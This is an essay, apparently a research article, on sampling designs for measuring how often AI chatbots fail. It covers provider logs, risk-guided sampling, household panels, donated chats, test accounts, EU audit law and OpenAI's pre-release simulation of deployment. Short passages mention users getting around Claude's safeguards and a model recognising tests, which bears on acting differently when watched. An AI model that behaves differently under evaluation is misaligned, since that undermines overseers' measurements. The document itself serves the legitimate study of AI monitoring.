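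Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on the tasks people bring to Claude, has a similar limitation. The September 2025 edition covered geographic differences in adoption. beSpacific's *OpenAI just released its biggest study on ChatGPT’s users* quotes its finding that educational tasks had risen from 9.3% to 12.4% of use, while coding was at 36%. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of sampled Claude.ai conversations in February 2026. If the unit is a conversation, the rise in education could mean more students or the same students asking more often. Comparisons between countries are ambiguous in the same way, since a few heavy users can raise a small country's share.

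### Tool calls and coding sessions

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the API tool calls that Anthropic sampled for its study of agents. If each coding task took 50 calls and every other task took five, those coding calls would come from only about 9% of the tasks.

The unit also affects how reassuring the safety figures look. Only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Sessions in SyFI's coding records averaged 92 calls. If irreversible actions were spread evenly and independently, a task of that length would have a 52% chance of including at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain tasks, because an agent that answers customers sends many emails and one that edits code may send none. The share of tasks with an irreversible action could therefore be far above 0.8% or quite close to it.

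Anthropic also drops groups of similar actions that come from too few calls or customers. This protects privacy, but a failure that affected three companies would not appear in the results.

Anthropic can link requests into sessions in Claude Code, unlike in the API, and heavy users of Claude Code behave differently from new ones. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Suppose nine new users run two sessions each in one week and one experienced user runs 40. At rates of 20% and 40%, the agent would run without step-by-step approval in 34% of sessions, but the average across users would be 22%.

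Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and its longest turns became somewhat shorter over the same weeks. Anthropic suggests that the new users may have changed the mix of turns, and that people may also have returned from holiday projects to work. Sampling accounts and following the same people through both months could separate these two effects.

Another Anthropic study of Claude Code used about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 each. With so few sessions per person, clustering reduces the sample's precision only slightly. Even with an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the design effect would be 1.14 if everyone supplied the same number of sessions.

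### One company's customers

Each of these samples covers one company's product, and AI use varies between products. Chatterji and colleagues found that programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, and contrast this with an earlier Anthropic study in which it made up 33% of work-related Claude conversations. The ChatGPT figure includes messages unrelated to work. Even if every programming message in that sample were work-related, programming would make up only about 13% of ChatGPT's work messages, which leaves most of the gap. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the gap partly to differences in who uses each product.

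The choice of product can also change the conclusions drawn from logs. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) used logs from several platforms to measure how exposed different occupations are to AI, and estimated how employment had changed in exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release. Changing only the platform changed the estimate by a factor of 1.9, and switching between one company's consumer and business channels reversed its sign.

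Given that result, excluding business customers looks like a serious limitation. Chatterji et al. and Sharma et al. studied only consumer use, so neither study can support a claim about the companies that build the same models into their own software.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared a survey of workers with logs from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. The correlation between any two of the four measures of which tasks people use AI for was below 0.4. Much of the disagreement seems to come from the software that sorts chats into tasks, rather than from differences in who uses each product. The software usually can't see the user's occupation, so it puts many chats into a few generic categories, a problem that better sampling wouldn't fix.

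### Sampling where failures are likely

A provider with a complete stream of records can sample most heavily where it expects problems and still get an unbiased estimate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the social media company Pinterest does this every day to estimate the share of views that go to posts that break its rules.

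1. An existing safety model gives each post a risk score. Posts without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median, so that new posts stay in the frame.
2. Software draws posts with probability *p*, proportional to views × (score + a small constant). The constant ensures that even the lowest-scoring post has some chance of selection. (Pinterest can also adjust how strongly views and scores count.)
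3. A language model reads each sampled post and decides whether it breaks the rules. It doesn't use the score.
4. Each post gets a weight of views/*p*. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the violating posts divided by the sum of all the weights.

A poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the weights correct for the score's effect on sampling. When the scoring model changes, Pinterest calculates the estimate with both versions and checks that the two results agree within their margins of error.

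A chatbot's reply usually has only one reader, so an AI provider could ignore view counts and sample by risk score alone. Suppose a service has a million interactions, 1,000 of them failures, and the score flags 10,000 as suspicious. An auditor who can read 2,000 could ignore the score, or read 1,000 from the suspicious group and 1,000 from the rest.

| Design | Failures she expects to find | Standard error of the estimated total |
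|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 2 | 707 |
| Guided, score catches 90% of failures | 90 | 327 |
| Guided, score catches 50% of failures | 51 | 707 |

With the good score, her sample is as precise as a simple random sample almost five times as large. With the mediocre score, she finds 25 times as many failures as she would with a simple random sample, but her estimate of the total is no more precise. Half of the failures are still among the 990,000 unsuspicious interactions, and each one she finds there has a weight of 990. She expects to find 0.5 of them, so the estimate depends mostly on whether she happens to find none, one or two.

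Pinterest's sampling found 6 to 11 times as many violating posts as sampling by views alone, depending on the policy. As the example shows, such figures don't measure the gain in precision, so Dobi and colleagues also track an effective sample size. They warn that it can be much smaller than the number of posts labelled if a few weights are very large. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, they can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in a policy's violation rate from one week to the next.

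They also give the standard correction for a labeller that makes mistakes:

true rate = (measured rate − *f*)/(*r* − *f*),

where *f* is the share of good items that it wrongly flags and *r* is the share of bad items that it catches. For rare failures, a tiny *f* matters a great deal. Suppose software flags 0.05% of messages, the same share as in OpenAI's suicide figure, with *r* at 80% and *f* at 0.03%. The true rate is then 0.025%, half the measured one. To pin down *f* to within 0.01 points, someone would have to check about 115,000 harmless messages. Pinterest prefers to monitor its labeller's errors instead of correcting the published figure for them.

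Even this system doesn't show how many people saw a violating post. Dobi and colleagues suggest sampling users first and then impressions from each user, but leave the details to future work. As with the heavy accounts, checking only some of each user's impressions would miss many of the people affected.

### What outsiders can check

The case for letting providers do the sampling is strong because only they can sample from all interactions, calculate each one's chance of selection and compare the result with exact totals.

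The objection is that nobody outside the provider can check the frame. If a provider omitted a group of accounts, on purpose or through a database error, the published rate and margin of error would look just as convincing. The provider also chooses the week, the unit and which results to publish. Pinterest, for example, keeps its actual violation rates confidential and reports only relative figures.

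OpenAI has made part of the process public. Chatterji and colleagues published most of the instructions for their classifiers, compared the classifiers' decisions with human judgements on WildChat, and released the classifiers' labels for 100,000 WildChat messages. Outsiders can use this material to test the classifiers, but not to check whether the sample of ChatGPT messages was complete.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR designed their own studies, each using roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The groups could publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic could review their work only for user privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people break its rules.

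Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes how the company drew the samples, excluded business and API customers, and for Claude Code used only people who had agreed to let the company train on their data. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers received categories and counts but never saw the conversations. An outside team from Imperial College London audited the release by trying to identify users, but did not check whether the samples were complete.

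Anthropic also altered or removed categories that Claude had produced from open-ended questions if they described how users had got around its safeguards. These categories accounted for 4.28% of conversations in the Stanford study, 3.85% in Oxford's and 2.96% in METR's. This hardly affects a study of how people collaborate with Claude, but it could remove much of the evidence from an audit of safeguards.

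Claude's answers need checking too. Anthropic warns that Claude will find a problem in every conversation if the question requires it to name one, so the results will overstate how often things go wrong. The company advises researchers to include an option such as "nothing notable". The groups tested their questions on WildChat first, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Anthropic concedes that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations.

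An outside auditor could test the frame without reading anyone's messages. She could open ordinary accounts, send conversations that she has recorded, and ask the provider to show that each one is in the table it will sample from. The Anthropic appendix describes planted conversations as a possible but impractical way to attack a study, partly because few would be selected in a random sample. Checking the frame avoids that problem because it happens before the sample is drawn. If she sends 300 test conversations and all of them are in the table, she can be 95% confident that the frame covers at least 99% of conversations like them. She would need a business customer's cooperation to do the same for business traffic.

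## What outsiders can sample: household panels, donated conversations and identifier spaces

An auditor without access to provider records can randomly sample YouTube videos or TikTok posts because anyone can open them. To sample private chatbot conversations, she has to ask the people who had them. When researchers have asked for such records, only a fifth to just over a quarter of people have handed them over.

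### Random YouTube videos

Every YouTube video has an eleven-character identifier in its web address, which YouTube assigns more or less at random. An outsider can therefore sample videos by searching random parts of the range of possible identifiers. *An Empirical Study of Affiliate Marketing Disclosures on YouTube and Pinterest* (2018) describes the usual method, prefix sampling. The researchers generated random five-character strings, used YouTube's search tool to find videos whose identifiers began with them, and collected 515,999 videos.

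Each character can take 64 values, so there are 64⁵, or about 1.07 billion, five-character prefixes. If an auditor searches 1,000 random prefixes and finds 14,000 videos, she can estimate the total as 14,000 × 1.07 billion/1,000, or about 15 billion. Every video has exactly one prefix, so all videos have the same chance of selection. Sampling videos in groups by prefix loses almost no precision, because videos that share a prefix have nothing else in common, unlike neighbouring fields, which often grow the same crop. The method depends on the search tool returning every match.

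McGrady, Zheng and colleagues drew a newer random sample of YouTube for *Dialing for Videos* (2023) by guessing video identifiers. Ethan Zuckerman, one of the researchers, explains in *How big is YouTube?* that if YouTube had a billion videos, only one random guess in 18.4 billion would find one. The team found shortcuts that made guessing about 32,000 times as efficient, and collected more than 10,000 random videos over several months.

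Random samples like these can show how incomplete a list is. *TubeCensus* (2026) sampled 34,000 of the 106 million YouTube channels on its list, counted their videos and estimated that the whole list accounts for 4.4 to 5.3 billion videos. That is 30% to 36% of the total that earlier random samples had suggested. The US Department of Agriculture similarly uses its area frame to measure how many farms its list lacks.

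### An hour of TikTok

Each TikTok post's identifier contains the time the user created the post. Steel, Ruths and colleagues (2025), in *Just Another Hour on TikTok*, worked out how TikTok builds the rest of the identifier and generated the possible identifiers for a chosen period. They estimate that this method finds over 99% of the posts from that period. They collected 5.16 million posts from 5 to 6 p.m. UTC on 10 April 2024.

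They also collected the 42nd minute of each of 24 hours to estimate that users created 269 million posts that day. In the hour they had collected in full, the 42nd minute had 97.3% as many posts as the average of the other minutes, so they corrected for that. The first minute of that hour had 28.5% more posts than the average of the others, probably because people schedule posts on the hour. If they had sampled the first minute of every hour without a correction, their total could have been over a quarter too high. An auditor who samples AI traffic by the minute should therefore draw a different random minute in each hour, since automated requests may also start on the hour.

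Steel and colleagues ran several checks on their sample. Post counts by country rose with population, as expected of a worldwide sample, but this is a weak check because TikTok's popularity varies by country. They also found that their method slightly under-represented some regions, and adjusted the country figures.

The error messages, the most useful check, showed that users had created about 12 million posts in that hour, fewer than half of which were still available. About 23% had been deleted, another 23% were now private, and about 7% were under review. Even a nearly complete frame of identifiers reaches only what is public on the day of collection. An auditor looking for harmful posts would miss those that TikTok had already removed.

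*TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) presents research tools for drawing random samples from YouTube and TikTok. An auditor could use such samples to study the AI output that people publish. In the one-minute samples, 0.5% of posts were labelled as containing AI-generated material, and Steel and colleagues found other posts that contained it without the label. But people choose which AI output to post, so these samples can't show how often the AI systems fail.

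### Why this doesn't work for private chats

A chatbot conversation may also have an identifier, but an outsider who guesses it still can't open the conversation, because the provider's server checks whether the visitor has logged in to the right account. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) notes that many chatbots allow some use without an account but keep features such as chat history for people who log in. TikTok's error messages reveal that a private post exists, but if a chatbot's server gives the same error for a private conversation as for one that never existed, an outsider can't even count conversations.

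Some users create public links to their conversations. An auditor might be able to sample those links, but she would get the conversations that people thought worth sharing.

An auditor shouldn't sample private conversations, even if a security flaw makes them readable. Someone who posts a public video expects strangers to watch it, but people tell chatbots in private about their health, relationships, money and state of mind. *Tracking Conversations* points out that a chat often reveals more personal context than a search does. A random sample of chats would include users who had never agreed to take part, and the friends and relatives they wrote about. The auditor needs the users' permission, so she has to sample people first and then ask for their conversations.

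### A household panel that recorded Google searches

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) is the closest existing study to an area sample of AI output. It used browsing records from 900 US adults in March 2025 to examine the AI summaries that Google puts above some search results. *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

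1. The polling company Ipsos draws home addresses from a US Postal Service file and invites people there to join a survey panel. The file may cover as much as 98% of the population, though some studies put it in the low 90s.
2. Some panel members agree to install an app that records which web pages they visit. Ipsos doesn't invite members who had no internet service when they joined the panel.
3. Pew bought the records of members who had also agreed to let Ipsos pass on their individual data.
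4. A scraping service repeated each Google search between 7 and 17 April, and Pew looked for an AI summary in the results.

Of 68,879 unique searches, 12,593 (18%) produced a summary. About 58% of the panel made at least one search that produced a summary during the month. These figures correspond to the per-interaction rate and the share of accounts affected, but they measure how often a summary appeared, and nobody checked whether the summaries were right.

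The fourth step limits what an auditor could do with such data. Pew recorded what Google showed a scraper between one and seven weeks after the original search. This gives a reasonable estimate of how often summaries appear, but Google may have rewritten a particular summary in the meantime. If the scraped version contains dangerous advice, the panel member may never have seen that advice.

The delay also affects Pew's best-known result. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and on 15% of visits to pages without one. If the scraper put some searches in the wrong group at random, the true gap is larger. But some of the gap may come from differences in what people were asking, since only 8% of searches with one or two words produced a summary, compared with 53% of those with ten or more.

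### Seventy-seven searches per person

Ipsos samples people, and all of a person's searches enter the data together. People made an average of 77 searches each, but the searches must be very unevenly spread. If each search had an independent 18% chance of producing a summary, someone who made 20 searches would have a 98% chance of getting at least one. Since 42% of the panel got none, many of the people in that group probably made very few Google searches on a tracked device.

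The margin of error for figures about the whole panel, such as the 58%, is ±4.9 percentage points, about the same as for a simple random sample of 400 people. The design effect is therefore about 2.2, because the weights vary from person to person. For the 91 people aged 18 to 29, the margin is ±13.7 points.

The 18% needs a separate calculation because it is a share of searches. Suppose the intraclass correlation is 0.05 and the standard deviation of searches per person equals the average. The formula for unequal clusters gives a design effect of 8.6. The 68,879 searches would be about as informative as 8,000 independent ones, and the margin of error would widen from ±0.29 points to about ±0.85. The 18% matches the raw counts exactly, so Pew appears not to have applied the panel weights. If so, heavy searchers count for more, and the figure describes these 900 people's searches rather than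 the country's.

### Who drops out of a panel

Pew started with people who had answered a pilot survey on the tracking panel in November 2023. By the end of March 2025, 28% of them had dropped out of the data.

| Stage | People left | Share of the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the pilot survey | 1,254 | 100% |
| Still in the main panel | 1,206 | 96% |
| Still in the tracking panel | 1,102 | 88% |
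| Agreed to let Ipsos pass on their data | 992 | 79% |
| Active on the tracking panel in March 2025 | 900 | 72% |

The largest losses probably came before those in the table, because everyone in the first row had already joined a survey panel and installed a tracking app. Suppose one invited household in ten joins the panel and a third of those accept tracking. After the losses in the table, the final data would come from about 2% of the households that Ipsos first drew. The chance of drawing each address is known, but researchers have to use a model to estimate the chance that its residents will agree to all the later steps.

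Pew's weights are an attempt at such a model. They start from each person's chance of being recruited and selected, then adjust the sample to match the US population on age, gender, education, race, region, party, religion, voter registration, volunteering and how often people use the internet. None of these measures what people ask an AI system. If people with embarrassing medical questions refuse tracking more often than others of the same age and education, the weights won't correct for it.

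The panel misses some activity even from people who stay in it. The app recorded only browser activity on registered devices, so it missed mobile apps and probably most work computers. If people ask longer questions at work, for example, the true share of searches with a summary is probably higher than 18%.

People may also behave differently because they know the app is running, for example by using another device for anything private. Pew's data can't show how often this happens, because Pew has no record of the same people's untracked browsing. In a panel that recorded chatbot use, researchers could test for it by asking new members for their chat history from before they joined and comparing its topics with those of the chats recorded afterwards.

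### Panels that record chatbot conversations

Pew could repeat a Google search because the web address contains the search terms. The address of a chatbot conversation doesn't include what the user typed, and Pew's scraper couldn't log in to read the page, so Chapekis and colleagues could report only that 13% of the panel visited the website of a generative AI tool during the month.

That share would be much higher now, particularly with apps included. In SSRS's *More Than Half of Americans Use AI Chat Weekly* (2026), 52% of US adults said they had used a major AI platform in the past week. SSRS used a probability-based panel, so its estimate of how many people use AI comes from a much better sample than most. But it asked people about their use and didn't record the AI's replies.

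At that rate, a panel of 900 people that recorded conversations would include about 470 weekly users. If a kind of failure affected 1% of users in a week, the auditor could expect to find about five affected users. If she found none, she could conclude only that the failure affects fewer than about 0.6% of users, and unequal weights would make even that bound too low. A panel of this size could measure common failures but would provide little information about rare and dangerous ones.

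No research group seems to have published results from a probability-based panel that records chatbot conversations, but the market research company MFour (2026) has a large opt-in panel. It reports collecting over a million ChatGPT conversations between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and expected to pass 50,000 monthly contributors by the end of June. According to MFour, the data include both sides of each conversation, and each row contains one message with an identifier for the panel member, the name of the model and typed placeholders for personal details.

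An auditor with access to this data could calculate rates per interaction and per person, and cluster her standard errors by panel member. But people volunteer for the panel, so nobody knows the chance that a given ChatGPT user will be in it, and the panel's size doesn't solve this. Comscore counted 244 million ChatGPT conversations on US desktop computers in March 2026, so most of the traffic is outside the panel, and the people behind it may differ from MFour's volunteers in ways an auditor can't detect from the data.

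### Who donates their chat history

Researchers can also ask people to download their chat history and donate it. The conversations took place before the request, so the users weren't writing for researchers. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason to prefer donated conversations to public chat logs, whose users know that others will read what they write. The paper doesn't measure how much that knowledge changes behaviour.

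Three hundred people recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, donated about 138,000 ChatGPT conversations in total. They used their right under European data protection law to obtain a copy of their data, and each received $5 for donating. The participants came from the United States and four European countries; 61% were men and only four were 65 or older.

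Karnam and colleagues required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity so they could study how use changes over time. This rule would exclude most people from an audit. A light user in the invented service, with one session a week, would need about two years to qualify if each session were one conversation. An auditor therefore can't use the data to estimate a per-account rate for all ChatGPT users, whatever weights they apply.

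*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of who drops out. The researchers wanted to know how often Prolific workers use ChatGPT to complete paid studies. In an earlier study, 2,884 people met the entry rules, which included using ChatGPT at least once a week, and 767 of them (27%) finished the study and donated their histories. The researchers later asked those 767 for their Prolific records as well, and 425 agreed.

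Those who agreed the second time had used ChatGPT about as much as those who didn't (a median of 0.252 conversations a day compared with 0.259), and the two groups were similar in age, gender, ethnicity and country. The second invitation didn't mention that the researchers would link the records to the chat histories, so people had less reason to refuse because of what was in their chats. The similarity is reassuring about the second request, but everyone in the comparison had already donated once, so it can't show how the 2,117 people who never donated differ from those who did.

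The linked records cover 712,930 submissions by 408 workers. ChatGPT contributed to an answer in 1.00% of submissions (95% interval 0.72% to 1.32%), although 68% of workers had used it at least once. 21 workers made 64% of the assisted submissions. The interval allows for clustering by worker and is about 13 times as wide as it would be if submissions were treated as independent. That implies a design effect of about 170, so the sample is about as informative as 4,200 independent submissions. These data measure user behaviour, but an AI failure equally concentrated in a few heavy accounts would cause a similar loss of precision.

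Participation was similar in a study of more than 900 German Facebook users, cited by Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026) in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data*. About 80% said they were willing to donate their data, but only about a third of those completed the process, or 27% of the whole group. People who trusted researchers were more likely to complete it.

In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 US users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. Of these, 237 (21%) donated chats, which they exported with a browser extension and could strip of sensitive passages before sending. Because everyone had answered the survey, Zhang and colleagues could compare donors with non-donors on more than age and gender. People who told chatbots more about themselves were more likely to donate, as were single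 people and those with lower well-being.

The text describes donors as heavier users of the service, but the regression table shows that heavier users were less likely to donate, so the relationship between use and donation is unclear. This matters for an audit because failure rates may differ between heavy and light users.

In 80% of the donated sessions, users sought emotional or social support. That figure is not a reliable estimate for all Character.AI users, because people who confide in chatbots were more likely to donate. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their analyses of the chats with a Heckman model, which estimates each person's chance of donating and also tries to allow for unmeasured differences. Their equation for that chance included gender, age, relationship status and length of use, but not self-disclosure or well-being. The correction therefore relies on statistical assumptions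 to account for differences in self-disclosure and well-being, although the survey measured both.

Donation gives researchers information about the user from outside the chat, which a provider's records usually lack. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) links the chats of 766 donors to their scores on a standard depression questionnaire. The 195 donors whose scores showed more severe symptoms supplied 46,490 of the 187,093 conversations. An auditor could use such data to check whether the model fails depressed users more often than others, and wouldn't have to guess from their messages who is depressed.

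### Why weighting by age doesn't repair a donation

Suppose half of a chatbot's users are under 40 and half are older. In both groups, 10% of conversations are about sensitive subjects, and the model fails in 5% of those and in 0.5% of the rest. The true failure rate is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 0.95%.

Younger people make up 80% of the donors, and donors of all ages remove half of their sensitive conversations. Of every 100 conversations, the auditor receives five sensitive ones and 90 others, so she finds a failure rate of (5 × 5% + 90 × 0.5%)/95 = 0.74%. Using weights to restore the balance between young and old doesn't change this rate, because it is the same in both groups.

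Weighting by age, region or gender would work if, among people in the same group, the chance of sharing a conversation were unrelated to whether the model failed in it. Donors can break this condition by deleting chats before the export or, in the system that Zhao, Magu and colleagues describe, by choosing which platforms, types of data and periods to share. Those choices protect donors and probably persuade more people to take part, so an auditor shouldn't remove them just to get a cleaner sample.

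She could instead weight by topic. If the provider publishes the share of conversations on sensitive subjects, she can double the weight of the donated sensitive conversations relative to the others and recover the true failure rate of 0.95%. But this assumes that the model fails as often in the sensitive conversations people share as in those they withhold. If it failed in 2% of the shared ones and 8% of the withheld ones, the true rate would still be 0.95%, but her estimate would be 0.65%.

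The donation software could also count how many conversations each person removes, without keeping their content. The auditor could then calculate the lowest and highest possible failure rates, as with business traffic that a provider doesn't store. If donors removed five in every 100, the rate across all their conversations would be between 0.7% and 5.7%. That range wouldn't cover people who refused to donate at all.

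### Testers in chosen places

Auditors can open accounts and send their own prompts, so they don't need anyone's private chats. They should use the product itself rather than the API. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) set up eleven accounts on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and sent the same questions through the chat websites and the API within seconds of each other. API answers were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4.

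They sent every request from the same network so that location could not explain the difference. To look for regional differences, an auditor would instead change only where each tester connects from and keep the prompts, language, account type and time the same.

Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, use the same kind of design. They sent three models requests that were identical except for the Chilean first name and surname of the person who seemed to be asking. The replies differed in wording, tone and content, most consistently for questions about employment. Since only the names changed, they are the likely cause.

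A regional test of this kind can show that the system treats the same question differently in two countries. Like any written test, it can't show how often people in either country receive bad replies. In the example below, the model is worse at medical questions in country B but equally good at everything else in both countries.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on medical questions | 10% | 20% |
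| Failure rate on other questions | 1% | 1% |
| Medical questions as a share of use | 10% | 2% |
| Failure rate in use | 1.9% | 1.4% |

Users in B meet fewer failures overall because they ask fewer medical questions. Testers could find the first two rows themselves, but the third would have to come from a provider, a panel or donated chats. Web traffic data doesn't supply it. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* estimates that average use in the countries it covers rose from about 18% of the population in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026. Such figures could help an auditor combine country results into a worldwide estimate, but they don't show what people in each country ask.

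### What European law gives an auditor

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) can give some outsiders access to a platform's own records. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) examines what the DSA requires of samples. The Act's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. These companies must assess the risks of their services every year and pay for an independent audit, usually by a firm such as KPMG or Deloitte. Approved researchers can also request data under the Act.

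The accompanying audit rules list sampling as a method. Auditors must explain their choice of sample size and technique, keep the risk of missing a problem low, and reach a "reasonable level of assurance". They must also consider regional and linguistic differences. The rules leave the design to the auditor. Sekwenz and colleagues argue that it should vary with the risk and that lawyers should help judge the sampled content. For example, an auditor who samples only election posts can study how the platform handles them, but she needs selection probabilities to estimate a rate for the whole service.

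Sekwenz and colleagues also distinguish samples drawn before moderation, which show what people tried to publish, from samples drawn after it, which show what other users could see. For a chatbot, an auditor could similarly sample the model's original replies to measure how the model behaves, or sample the replies left after safety filters have blocked some to measure what reaches users.

Researchers who get data under the law should check that it is complete. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes a way to do this from outside. The study's researchers first collected the posts that appeared in the feeds of test accounts. Between March and June 2025, they looked up each TikTok post by its identifier in TikTok's official research interface and counted it as missing if they got no result or an error.

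The DSA's audit duties apply to a chatbot only if the Commission designates it, which requires that it count as an online platform or search engine and have enough users. Google Search has been designated since 2023, so its AI summaries are the easiest case. A chatbot that searches the web could plausibly count as a search engine, but private conversations fit less well into a law designed mainly for content that platforms show to the public. The Commission keeps designating more services, so an auditor should check the current list before relying on the DSA for access to a chatbot's records.

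## How public logs compare with provider records

Outsiders who can't randomly sample private conversations can still download a public log such as WildChat. Researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI have each compared WildChat with random samples from their own company's records, which is the closest thing to a direct test of how representative it is. WildChat represents typical users poorly, but when OpenAI's researchers ran new models on its conversations, most failure rates were within about a factor of three of those in ChatGPT.

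### Two samples from Copilot

Hicke and Tomlinson drew two samples from Bing Copilot's records for April to September 2024. The conversation sample, drawn day by day, contains 175,061 conversations. For the user sample, they sorted people by the number of days on which they had used Copilot and took about 250 from each level, from one day up to 50 or more. They kept everything these 11,905 users had written, which came to 812,650 conversations.

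The conversation sample describes the average conversation, so an auditor could use it to estimate the share of conversations that contain a failure. It can't show how one person's use changes over time, because it probably contains very few conversations from any one person.

The user sample can show that, and it contains enough heavy users to compare them with light ones. But a plain average over the sample doesn't describe any real population, because about half of its users were active on 26 days or more, while far more Copilot users were active on a few days than on many. To estimate a per-account rate, an auditor would have to weight each activity level by its share of all users.

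The two samples also show different amounts of change. Over the six months, Copilot use as a whole changed about three times as much as individual users' use did. Hicke and Tomlinson attribute this to newcomers, who behaved differently from earlier users. A failure rate could similarly fall because new users ask easier questions, even if nothing improves for existing users.

Both samples leave out anyone who had used Copilot between January and March 2024, because Hicke and Tomlinson wanted to follow people from their first conversation. That rule probably removed many of the most regular users, so the real mix of Copilot conversations may be somewhat closer to WildChat's than their comparison suggests.

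### Heavy users and automated requests

The table shows the share of conversations on several topics. Light users were active on one to ten days and heavy users on 26 or more.

| Topic | Copilot, light | Copilot, heavy | WildChat, light | WildChat, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% | 13.1% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 14.9% |
| Health and medicine | 6.5% | 8.0% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
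| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Even WildChat's light users wrote more about programming than Copilot's heavy users did. Hicke and Tomlinson measured the overall difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence in topics was 0.28 between WildChat and Copilot's light users, and 0.19 between WildChat and Copilot's heavy users. Hicke and Tomlinson suspect WildChat attracted experienced users because its chatbot was on Hugging Face, a website popular with AI developers.

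Copilot may itself be unusual because it is attached to a search engine. But programming made up only 4.2% of messages in the ChatGPT sample that Chatterji and colleagues studied, which also suggests that WildChat overrepresents programming.

Heavy Copilot users completed their tasks more often than light users, by 19 percentage points for summaries and 4 points for simple factual questions. Counting incomplete tasks as model failures would make the failure rate lower per conversation than per account, the reverse of the invented service, but the completion measure is too weak to support that conclusion. Software judged completion, and two people who checked 300 WildChat conversations agreed with each other on only 62% of them. Many conversations the software marked incomplete contained no task, only a greeting such as "Hi".

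Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39% of the conversations in WildChat-4.8M were templated. They counted a conversation as templated if at least 100 conversations began with the same 500 characters, and they found 774 such templates. The most common one, which tells the model to play a character in a gaming group's chat, appears 200,698 times. If a model failed on every copy, that template alone would add 6.3 percentage points to its failure rate. Keeping one copy of each template makes sense only if the auditor wants to exclude automated traffic from the target population.

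The log is also very concentrated by network address. Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 addresses that had supplied roughly a fifth of the conversations. Those addresses averaged 218 conversations each, compared with 1.4 for the rest. An address with that many might belong to an enthusiast, a university or a program.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that the standard release of WildChat-4.8M contains 3.2 million conversations because its collectors removed another 1.54 million as toxic. An audit that used this release to calculate a rate of toxic replies would mostly measure how well that filter worked. Providers' published figures may have a similar gap. Gupta and colleagues suspect that companies count erotic conversations under broad headings such as content creation.

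### Replaying conversations with a new model

WildChat's unusual mix of users matters to an auditor only if it changes the failure rate. OpenAI's researchers could measure any such change because they had built a method for predicting failure rates from old conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

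1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent traffic with the current model.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including the drawn message, and delete the rest.
3. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
4. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, then have software grade every reply for each known kind. The share of replies with a given failure is the forecast.
5. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

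Every eligible user message has the same chance of selection, so the forecast is a per-interaction rate. It can't give the share of accounts affected, because the researchers removed account identifiers before the analysis.

The frame covers ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and any conversation with an attached file. The post-release sample has the same exclusions. An accurate forecast therefore shows that the method works for this part of the traffic, but not whether it works for the rest.

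Because the contexts come from real use, the model is less likely to recognise a test. When GPT-5.2 had to classify records as real use or a test, it labelled 5.4% of real traffic, 5.1% of simulated traffic and at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations as tests.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for each of three models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. On a logarithmic scale, the 60 forecasts correlated at 0.91 with the rates in use. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 typically meant a true rate of about 7 or 15.

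The simulation's forecasts were also usually right about whether a failure would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared them with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Of the 13 cases where a rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts predicted the direction correctly for 12 and the difficult prompts for seven.

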